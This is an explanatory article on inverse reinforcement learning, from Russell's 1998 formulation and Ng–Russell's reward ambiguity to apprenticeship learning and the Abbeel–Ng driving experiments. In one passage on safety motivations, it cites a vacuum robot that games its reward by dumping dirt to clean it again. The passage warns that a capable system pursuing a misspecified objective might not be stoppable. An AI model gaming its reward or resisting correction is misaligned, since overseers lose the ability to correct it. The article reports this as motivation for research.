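# Inverse reinforcement learning: from robotics research to AI safety

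## Rewards, policies and inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and the name also covers the algorithms that attempt this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998 in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, partly to model the behaviour of people and animals. Roboticists were the first to use IRL heavily, teaching a remote-controlled helicopter difficult manoeuvres, and others used it to predict taxi drivers' routes. Researchers worried about AI safety later took it up, hoping that a machine could learn what people value in much the way that a robot learns a task from a demonstration.

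### A drive home as a decision problem

Work in the field nearly always describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a decision problem using states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a discount factor and a reward function. A drive home from work can illustrate all five.

The car is in one of six states: at the junction outside the office, on the High Street, in a jam on the High Street, on the first half of the ring road, on the second half, or at home. The driver chooses an action only at the junction, where a left turn leads to the High Street and a right turn to the ring road. A car on the High Street goes straight home half the time and runs into the jam the other half. Every other move is certain. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

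The reward function assigns a number to each state or, in many versions, to each combination of state and action. For example, getting home might be worth 10 and end the trip, while sitting in the jam is worth −4 and every other state is worth 0. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90% of its full value and a reward two steps ahead for 81%.

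A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes it. "Always turn right at the junction" is a policy. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there onwards:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The Q-value of an action is the same sum for an agent that takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy there is a shortcut, Bellman's equation, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat as the common foundation of IRL and its counterpart in economics. It ties each value to the values one step further on:

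Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in s

P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Working backwards from home fills in all the numbers.

| State | Reward | What follows | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 10 | The trip ends | 10 |
| Jam | −4 | Home | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
| High Street | 0 | Home or jam, half the time each | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 6.75 |
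| Ring road, second half | 0 | Home | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Ring road, first half | 0 | Second half | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Junction | 0 | High Street (left) or ring road (right) | 7.29, by turning right |

At the junction, turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 6.75, or about 6.08, and turning right has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, so the best policy is to turn right.

The forward problem is to find a policy given a reward function. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error, so it can find a good policy even when the agent does not know the transition probabilities. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward function.

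Suppose an observer knows the map and the odds of a jam, assumes that getting home is worth 10, and sees the driver turn right every evening. Let c be the unknown penalty for the jam. Turning left is worth 7.695 − 0.405c, and turning right is worth 7.29 regardless of c. A driver who maximises reward would therefore turn right every time only if c is at least 1. The observer has learned something about the driver's priorities, but a range of reward functions fits the same behaviour equally well.

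### Copying the driver or planning from the reward

A simpler way to learn from the driver is to copy them. Behavioural cloning applies supervised learning to the demonstrator's record to fit a rule that maps states to actions, without using a reward. From the evenings described above, it would learn the rule "at the junction, turn right", which works perfectly on those roads.

Now suppose the council rebuilds the junction so that the right turn ends in a cul-de-sac and a new slip road straight ahead joins the ring road. The cloned rule sends the car into the cul-de-sac, where it earns no reward. A planner with the driver's reward function and the new map runs the same calculation as before and goes straight on, for the full 7.29, even though the driver never did so. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out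 of a Stanford course, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Copying the expert's turns fails at intersections the expert never visited, but a learned preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies anywhere in the city.

The argument holds only if the reward is correct enough for the change in question. At the rebuilt junction, any value of c above 1 gives the right answer. But if the council had instead made the ring road one stage longer, a driver who gives the jam a penalty of 2 should switch to the High Street, while one who gives it a penalty of 4 should not, and the old record is consistent with both drivers.

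Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran something close to the junction test in simulation. They cloned a driving policy from recorded trips in Boston and tested it on Singapore's roads, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its goal in 42% of test scenarios, and in 36% it failed after leaving the road. They then continued training the policy on Singapore's map, without any Singapore driving data, using a hand-written reward: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the policy from straying far from the cloned one. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when in training they tested it. The same training on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore. This fits the junction example, since the reward carries over between cities but the policy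 has to be learned again on each map.

Wang and colleagues wrote the reward themselves, so their experiment supports only half of the case for IRL. It suggests that a reward can transfer to a new setting, but doesn't show whether anyone could have inferred that reward by watching drivers in Boston. When they trained a policy from scratch on the reward alone, it reached its goals almost every time but drove noticeably less like a human. The reward's three terms were enough to get cars to their destinations but left out much of how people drive.

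Cloning is simple, and it often works. Its standard weakness is what Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. Small errors take the robot into situations slightly different from those in the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors that take it further away still. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the robot act, collecting the states it reaches, and having the expert label each one with the right action before the next round of training. This helps a great deal, as long as an expert is available for every new kind of situation. More data helps too. A policy that Wang and colleagues cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenarios reached only 55%, but they note that cloning needs a lot of data and that this was a small amount.

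Economists make a similar distinction for similar reasons. As Rawat and Rust explain, a statistical summary of past choices can predict the effect of a new policy if the records contain enough variation, but often they do not. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records offer little basis for forecasting the effect of a tax cut. In a 2022 study, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed how owners with those preferences would behave under other taxes. IRL is appealing for the same reason, since preferences, if they can be inferred, support predictions about situations that nobody has yet been in.

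### Why engineers wanted this, and why safety researchers did

For some tasks, the reward is easy to write down. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs trained on that reward by playing themselves have surpassed the best human players. A reward for driving is harder to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of the things a driver balances on a highway: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng write that they can drive competently but could not confidently supply the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the robot did what they wanted, and that this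 was a serious obstacle to using reinforcement learning.

Arora and Doshi give the smaller example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might award +1 whenever the car brings its speed closer to that of the car it must follow. This reward doesn't stop the car from cutting in too close to the vehicle behind, so the designer must add a second term and balance the two. Showing the car a few hundred good merges is much easier, and recorded traffic data already contains them.

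Recovering the reward also lets an engineer add to it, which cloning a policy does not. *rePIRL* (2026), which applies IRL to language models that reason in steps, concedes that one can often learn a nearly optimal policy from expert examples without any reward. It argues for recovering the reward anyway, because a developer can combine it with others, such as a penalty on long-winded reasoning, and train a model that improves on the examples.

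Safety researchers started from the same difficulty but worried that a badly written reward might not be correctable. To a robotics engineer, such a reward is mostly a nuisance, because the robot misbehaves and the engineer changes the weights. This works only if somebody notices the fault and can still correct it. In an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. This policy scores highest under the reward as written, so the fault is in the reward rather than the robot. The result is harmless in a vacuum cleaner, but a much more capable system would pursue a wrongly written objective in the same way, with far more means of doing so, and people might not be able to stop it and try another reward.

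One proposed answer is value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value instead of being given a fixed objective. IRL looked like an obvious way to do this, since human behaviour is plentiful and nobody can write human values down. Abbeel and Ng had already suggested in a footnote that the true reward in driving may be the driver's "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but very hard to express as a function of where the cars are. They instead used features that a program could measure, such as collisions and lanes, but it is not clear what the corresponding features would be for a whole human life. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal posted to a forum for AI safety research, takes the eventual aim of IRL to be understanding human goals. It points out that the usual algorithms assume a finite set of states and often leave unspecified how a machine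 would turn raw observations into a record of human actions.

Russell stated the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it. Between 2004 and 2010 roboticists made IRL practical. Abbeel and Ng reproduced several driving styles in a simulator, and Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled real driving with a probabilistic version. From 2011 to 2016 writers on AI safety adopted IRL as a candidate method for value learning. In 2016 Russell and colleagues introduced assistance games, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games a person and a machine share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained systems on preference comparisons, which are people's judgements of which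 of two behaviours is better. Developers later used this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to tune chatbots. From 2024 researchers returned to IRL for use with language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review that work and describe text generation as an MDP in which only the reward is unknown. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token to the text.

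The successes in robotics came under favourable conditions. Engineers had usually listed the relevant features beforehand, the demonstrator was attempting a single known task, and anyone could see whether the helicopter was flying. If the robot performed as well as its teacher, it hardly mattered whether the inferred reward matched the teacher's. It matters a great deal when a machine is meant to learn what people value, because the machine will act on the inferred reward in situations that no teacher has demonstrated. How far the robotics results apply to values depends on which of these conditions they needed, and on whether the same conditions hold for a person's values.

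## The 1998–2000 formulation and why behaviour does not determine a reward

In Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Each guards against a wrong inference. Without knowing what a driver could see, an observer might wrongly conclude that she likes traffic jams because she turned into one. The observer also needs to know where the road goes to tell what a turn is for. Later proofs showed that variety in the circumstances matters a great deal.

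Russell's references reflect his interest in modelling animals and include two studies of horses and a model of how bees forage. A 1981 study relates a horse's gait to the energy it uses, and a 1991 study attributes the switch from trot to gallop to a mechanical trigger. A horse that saves energy and a horse that spares its legs may change gait at nearly the same speed, so telling them apart is an inverse problem. A bee may weigh nectar against distance, time and danger, and a biologist cannot know the weights beforehand.

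Russell also drew on economics, citing Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, Sargent's 1978 work on firms' demand for labour, and Rust's 1994 paper on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch place these works in a longer history in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Keeney and Raiffa studied choices with immediate outcomes, while Sargent studied choices that play out over time. Inverse optimal control, which is older, is the same problem in engineering terms, with a controller that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. In 1964 Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of its cost function.

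The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives two uses for the method: acquiring skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and finding out what a natural system is optimising. AI safety was not a stated purpose, and none of the works Russell cited in 1998 is about the dangers of AI. When safety researchers adopted the method, they also took on the difficulty at the centre of Ng and Russell's paper, which is that behaviour does not determine a reward.

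### Which rewards fit a given policy

Ng and Russell began with an easy case. The observer knows every transition probability and the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it has not visited, and assumes the policy is optimal. There are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state.

Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the chances of each next state after action a. To simplify the notation, renumber the actions in each state so that the agent always takes a₁. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and V for the list of values. For the agent's policy, Bellman's equation then reads:

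V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is less than 1. The policy is optimal if no other action does better in any state:

R + γP_a₁V ≥ R + γP_aV, for every other action a

R appears on both sides and cancels. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, this leaves the requirement that P_a₁V be at least P_aV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

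(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Each row is a linear inequality that compares the agent's choice in one state with one alternative. A reward function makes the policy optimal if and only if it satisfies all of them. But R = 0 always satisfies them, because it makes every left-hand side 0 and every action equally good.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how many other rewards fit the same behaviour. The agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state, and γ is 0.9. It moves to B and stays there. Staying in B forever is worth R(B)(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10R(B), and starting from A is worth R(A) + 9R(B). From either state, choosing B next is at least as good as choosing A exactly when 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A), and this inequality is all that the behaviour reveals about the reward.

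| R(A) | R(B) | What the reward would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B is mildly good |
| 0 | 1000 | B is enormously good |
| −100 | −99 | Both are terrible, B slightly less so |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing matters |

While A and B are the only states, the top three rows lead to the same decisions. Suppose a door opens from B to a third state, C, where the agent can also stay. The agent should go through if R(C) is greater than R(B), but the record contains nothing about C. Setting R(C) by some other means does not help much, because the three rows can now lead to different decisions. If C is worth 0, an agent with the rewards (0, 1) stays in B, while one with (−100, −99) leaves. If C is worth 500, the agent with (0, 1) leaves, while one with (0, 1000) stays.

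If the door had been open all along, the agent's failure to use it would show that C is worth no more than B, but not how much less it is worth. C might be slightly worse than B or catastrophic, and an agent that behaves well would avoid it either way. This makes it harder to learn human values from behaviour, since people rarely demonstrate how bad the worst outcomes are.

### Picking one reward from the set

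Ng and Russell's response was to add a preference among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer, describes the two rules of thumb they used. A good candidate should make the agent's action clearly better than the next-best one, and it should keep the rewards small, preferably with most of them at zero. Both rules, with a cap on the size of any one reward, fit into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

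maximise Σₛ [the smallest entry for state s in (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, over all a other than a₁] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the condition above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The sum in brackets is the margin by which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives. The term after it is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the rewards and tends to push small ones all the way to zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

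In the two-state world the margin is R(B) − R(A) in each state, so the program maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). With a cap of 1, it returns −1 for A and 1 for B whenever λ is below 2, and 0 for both whenever λ is above 2. The data determine only the direction of the preference, while the cap sets the size of the rewards and λ determines whether there is a preference at all. Ng and Russell called their rules heuristics, which is fair, since the agent's behaviour gives no reason to choose a reward with a wide margin over one with a narrow margin.

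They also gave algorithms for two harder cases. When there are too many states to list, as with the position and speed of a car, the observer writes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features and looks for the weights. According to Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, the program checks the inequalities at only a sample of states, and it penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because there may be no weights that make the policy exactly optimal.

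When the observer has only recorded trajectories, the algorithm starts with a randomly generated policy to compare with the demonstrator's. In each round, it estimates the value of the demonstrator's policy and of every comparison policy by averaging over sampled runs, then picks the reward weights that give the demonstrator's policy the largest advantage in value over the others. It finds an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the comparison policies for the next round. Parr judges this procedure impractical but an important first step.

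The tests were small. In one, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a replication Shaz-5 posted on GitHub, recovered a reward close to the true one. The grid suited the method because only one square carried a reward, and the method's penalty favours solutions with few non-zero rewards. Another test used the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to back up one side of a valley to gather enough speed to climb the other. In these tests the experimenters could check their results against the true reward, which is unknown for a bee or a person.

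Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The true reward function may well be all of these things, but their theorem shows that a reward that fits the behaviour is not necessarily the true one.

### Reward shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found another source of ambiguity in 1999 while studying which extra rewards a designer can safely give a learning agent. Designers often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In a chess example from a University of Edinburgh lecture, the program is rewarded for winning or losing, and the designer might add 0.1 for capturing a pawn and 0.5 for capturing a queen. These additions can change the best way to play, since the program may chase the queen when it should be defending its king.

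Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward for moving from s to s′ is

R′(s, s′) = R(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any trajectory, the discounted potential added on entering a state cancels the discounted potential subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best whatever the transition probabilities are.

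A designer can use potential-based shaping to change the reward without changing which policies are optimal, so an observer cannot tell from optimal behaviour alone whether the reward has been shaped. In the two-state world with rewards (0, 1), for example, Φ could be 0 at A and 10 at B.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
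| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

The original reward function rewards the agent for being in B. The shaped one rewards it for arriving in B, gives it nothing for staying and penalises it for leaving. The two functions give quite different accounts of what the agent cares about, but they lead to the same behaviour.

The difference can also matter in practice. Suppose the observer stores the shaped numbers by state and action, as many IRL methods do, so that pressing "switch" in A is worth 9. Someone then rewires the controls in A so that "switch" does nothing and "stay" leads to B. An agent with the original reward presses "stay" and gets to B, but an agent with the stored numbers presses "switch" forever, collecting 9 each time, and would even leave B to do so. Storing the 9 as a reward for the *move* from A to B would have avoided this. But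 before the rewiring, pressing the switch and moving to B always happened together, so the observer could not tell from the record which of them carried the reward.

### What further data can settle

Recording more of the same behaviour in the same environment does not remove any of this ambiguity. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) asked what an observer could learn by watching one person perform many tasks. They split the reward into a known part specific to each task, such as parking the car, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers or respect for the law. Safety had become an explicit motive by 2017, and the paper cites the AI safety literature on badly specified rewards.

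An observer who can choose the tasks can estimate the rewards precisely. Amin and colleagues build an environment in which the person, in each state, either stays put or leaves for a reference state whose reward is fixed at 0. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty to staying and watches what the person does. If the penalty for staying in state C is 0.5, a person who stays values C at 0.5 or more, and a person who leaves values it at 0.5 or less. The observer then chooses the next bonus or penalty to test the midpoint of the remaining range. Each demonstration covers all the states at once, so if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow every reward to an interval about 0.002 wide.

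This solves the problem of state C, but it requires putting a person in C. An experimenter can do that in a grid. For the outcomes that matter most to safety, such as a war or a lethal accident, the test would have to offer someone a real choice of whether to remain in one. An experimenter could ask hypothetical questions instead, but the answers would be statements rather than demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a machine that can't choose its tasks. The machine keeps a region of rewards that are still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. When it acts badly enough to surprise the person, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the machine removes the part of the region that the demonstration contradicts. The number of surprises is at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε), where d is the number of unknown weights and ε is the loss that the person will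 tolerate. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065, though there may be far fewer surprises in practice. The bound counts every surprise equally, however large the loss. It covers only the tasks the machine meets, and the machine may never learn the true reward.

Another kind of information comes from an agent's mistakes. Cao and colleagues study an agent that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, which mathematicians call entropy regularisation. Its choices follow a version of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

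π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

This λ measures how random the agent is and is unrelated to the penalty in Ng and Russell's program. A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which action is best. With λ at 1, an agent that picks the better of two actions nine times in ten reveals that the two actions' Q-values differ by log 9, or about 2.2. An observer who knows λ therefore learns how strongly the agent prefers an action, as well as which action it prefers.

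Even so, the reward remains ambiguous. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, and the choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The missing n numbers are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can pick any value function v and find exactly one reward that goes with it:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

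The terms in v have the same form as reward shaping, averaged over where the action might lead. Behaviour shows that an action is attractive, but not whether the agent values the action itself or what it leads to. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can separate the two by watching agents with the same reward under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments. This determines the reward except for a constant added everywhere, which never affects a decision. They warn that if the environments differ too little, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

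Economists had already worked out most of this. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) credits the core result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and proves that the economists' standard model and the entropy-regularised model make identical predictions. In the economists' model, the agent is perfectly rational but has temporary reasons for its choices that the observer cannot see. In the entropy-regularised model, the agent likes to vary its actions. An observer cannot distinguish between these explanations from any record of states and actions.

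Economists usually address this problem by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the known quantity is the cost of a new engine. All the other rewards can then be calculated from the choice probabilities, but they are only as accurate as the assumed ones. Anyone can look up the price of an engine, but it is hard to think of an action with an equally uncontroversial value in every situation a person might face.

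Machine-learning researchers have tried to recover the reward without declaring anything about it in advance. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2017, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang finds that this split recovers the true reward only if the reward depends on states alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

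### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer doesn't always need to know the true reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited data of each kind, and proposed judging that ambiguity by how the reward will be used. The ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that use.

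| Unlimited data on | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal choices, with ties split evenly | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational choices | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of two trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of moves that cannot happen |
| The exact total reward of each trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state, and the rewards of moves that cannot happen |

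Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones when the noise depends on the reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent errs less often when an error would lose more reward, so its errors carry information about the reward. Errors made at random at a fixed rate carry no such information. Noisy comparisons are nearly as informative as exact scores for the same reason.

Skalse later proved that each row of the table except the top one is enough to rank all policies correctly, and concluded that the ambiguity is not much of a problem in practice. This result applies to the environment that produced the data, and it assumes that the observer has the right model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. The ambiguity is much worse if the observer has to infer that model too.

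*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the same test to explain why researchers could ignore the issue in so many IRL papers. In the problems they studied, every reward that fitted the data worked as well as the true one. Trouble appeared when researchers tried to use a recovered reward in a new environment. The rewired switch is an example of this failure. A machine that only has to reproduce the trip from A to B with the old controls can use either reward in the shaping example, without identifying which is the agent's own.

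## Apprenticeship learning: matching an expert without recovering the reward

Apprenticeship learning means learning to perform a task as well as a demonstrator, which doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's true reward. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, then at Stanford, built a method on this idea, using IRL as one step. They proved that the learner ends up nearly as good as the demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's own reward, even if that reward remains unknown.

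### Feature expectations

The proof needs an assumption about the form of the reward. A designer lists k features of a state, each a number from 0 to 1, such as whether the car is touching another car or whether it is in the right-hand lane. The reward has to be a weighted sum of these features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. The learner is given the features but not the weights. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1 so that every reward stays between −1 and 1.

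The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted average amounts of each feature that it produces:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the value of the policy is simply w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore worth the same, whatever the weights. Now suppose that the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then

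|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The double bars denote a vector's length. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 has length at most 1. The two policies' values therefore differ by at most ε under every allowed w, including the true one. For example, a learner that matches the expert's collision rate and time in the right-hand lane does not need to know which of the two the expert cares about.

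### Guess, plan, compare

A planner can maximise a reward, but it cannot aim directly at a set of feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng get around this with a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

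Step 2, the IRL step, is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Here, one group is the expert's feature expectations and the other is the learner's.

When the loop stops, the collection contains, for any allowed weights, at least one policy that is no more than ε worse than the expert. This holds for the true weights too, but the program can't determine which policy is good enough under them. A designer can watch the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the learner can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

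Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which keeps a running mixture of policies. In each round, the reward weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's. For example, say the expert never collides and spends 60% of the time in the right-hand lane, and the planner returns the policies below. Each pair of numbers gives the share of time in collision, then the share in the right-hand lane.

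| Round | Weights (collision, right lane) | Best policy for those weights | New mixture | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.2, 0.2 (arbitrary) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0 | 0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.14 |

In round 3 the weights would be −0.1 and 0.1. The weight on the right-hand lane has gone from 0.4 to 0 to 0.1, although the expert's preferences have not changed, because it measures how far the mixture still falls short of the expert on that feature. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano prefers to call the learned reward a classifier because it distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

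Both versions stop after a number of rounds that is at most of the order of

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

The limit grows slightly faster than the number of features, and halving ε roughly quadruples it. It does not depend on the number of states, although planning in each round still takes longer with more states.

This assumes that the learner knows the expert's feature expectations exactly. In practice, it averages over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if

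m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,200 demonstrations. For the same features and tolerance, the constants in their proof give a limit of about 11,000 rounds. Both numbers are worst cases, and the experiments needed far less. In one, the learner had to cross a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each, and about a tenth of the regions carried a reward. It came close to the expert after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. The grid was a favourable case because the experimenters built the true reward from the same features they gave the learner.

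### Five ways to drive

The driving test had no true reward to compare with. One author drove a simulated car along a highway at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic. The speed was fixed, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The car could drive in any of three lanes or on the grass on either side. Five of the 15 features recorded which of these positions it was in, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

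The author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style:

- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, then prefer the lanes further to the right, and any lane to the grass.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** stay in the right-hand lane, but go off the road to avoid hitting cars.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive on the grass to the right, but come back to hit cars in the right-hand lane.
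- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, crashing into any that are in the way.

For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the loop for 30 rounds and chose a policy by looking at the results. They report that the chosen policy reproduced the style every time. The table compares the nice and nasty drivers and gives each feature as a share of driving time.

| Feature | Nice: expert | Nice: learner | Nice: weight | Nasty: expert | Nasty: learner | Nasty: weight |
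|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 0.008 | 6.3% | 10.5% | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 0.008 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 0.032 | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.058 |
| Off-road left | 0% | 0.04% | −0.044 | 0% | 0% | −0.110 |
| Off-road right | 6.6% | 7.6% | −0.004 | 0% | 0% | −0.006 |

The nasty expert was in contact with another car for about 14 seconds of the two minutes, and the learner collided slightly more. The method learned to hit cars as readily as to avoid them, because collision frequency is one of the quantities it matches to the expert's behavior.

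The learner's behavior did not match the teacher's closely on every feature. The nasty learner spent about a third less time in the middle lane than its teacher did. This difference hardly matters if the teacher only wanted to hit cars, but it would matter a lot if the teacher valued driving in the middle lane. The person choosing the final policy could overlook differences that didn't matter because they knew what the demonstrator had been trying to do, which the 15 features did not capture.

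Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee this. The "right lane nasty" and "middle lane" experts both spent 6% of the time in collisions, the first on purpose and the second through indifference. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first, the largest weight reported for that style, but only 0.009 for the second, compared with 0.813 for being in the middle lane. The weights distinguish the two drivers, but taken literally, they also imply that the indifferent driver slightly preferred colliding to not colliding.

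### What the guarantee leaves out

Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and "not on recovering the true underlying reward function". The two aims can require different data. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner that already knows which of two actions is better in some state may not need more information about the rewards there. A learner trying to recover the reward itself would still need that information.

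The guarantee still depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the chosen features, or close to one. If the features miss up to r of the reward at each step, the learner can lose up to an additional 2r/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.1, this extra loss can reach 2, where the largest possible value is 10. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is reasonable for a driver who mostly cares about lanes and collisions, but less reassuring if the true reward is the driver's happiness, as their footnote suggested.

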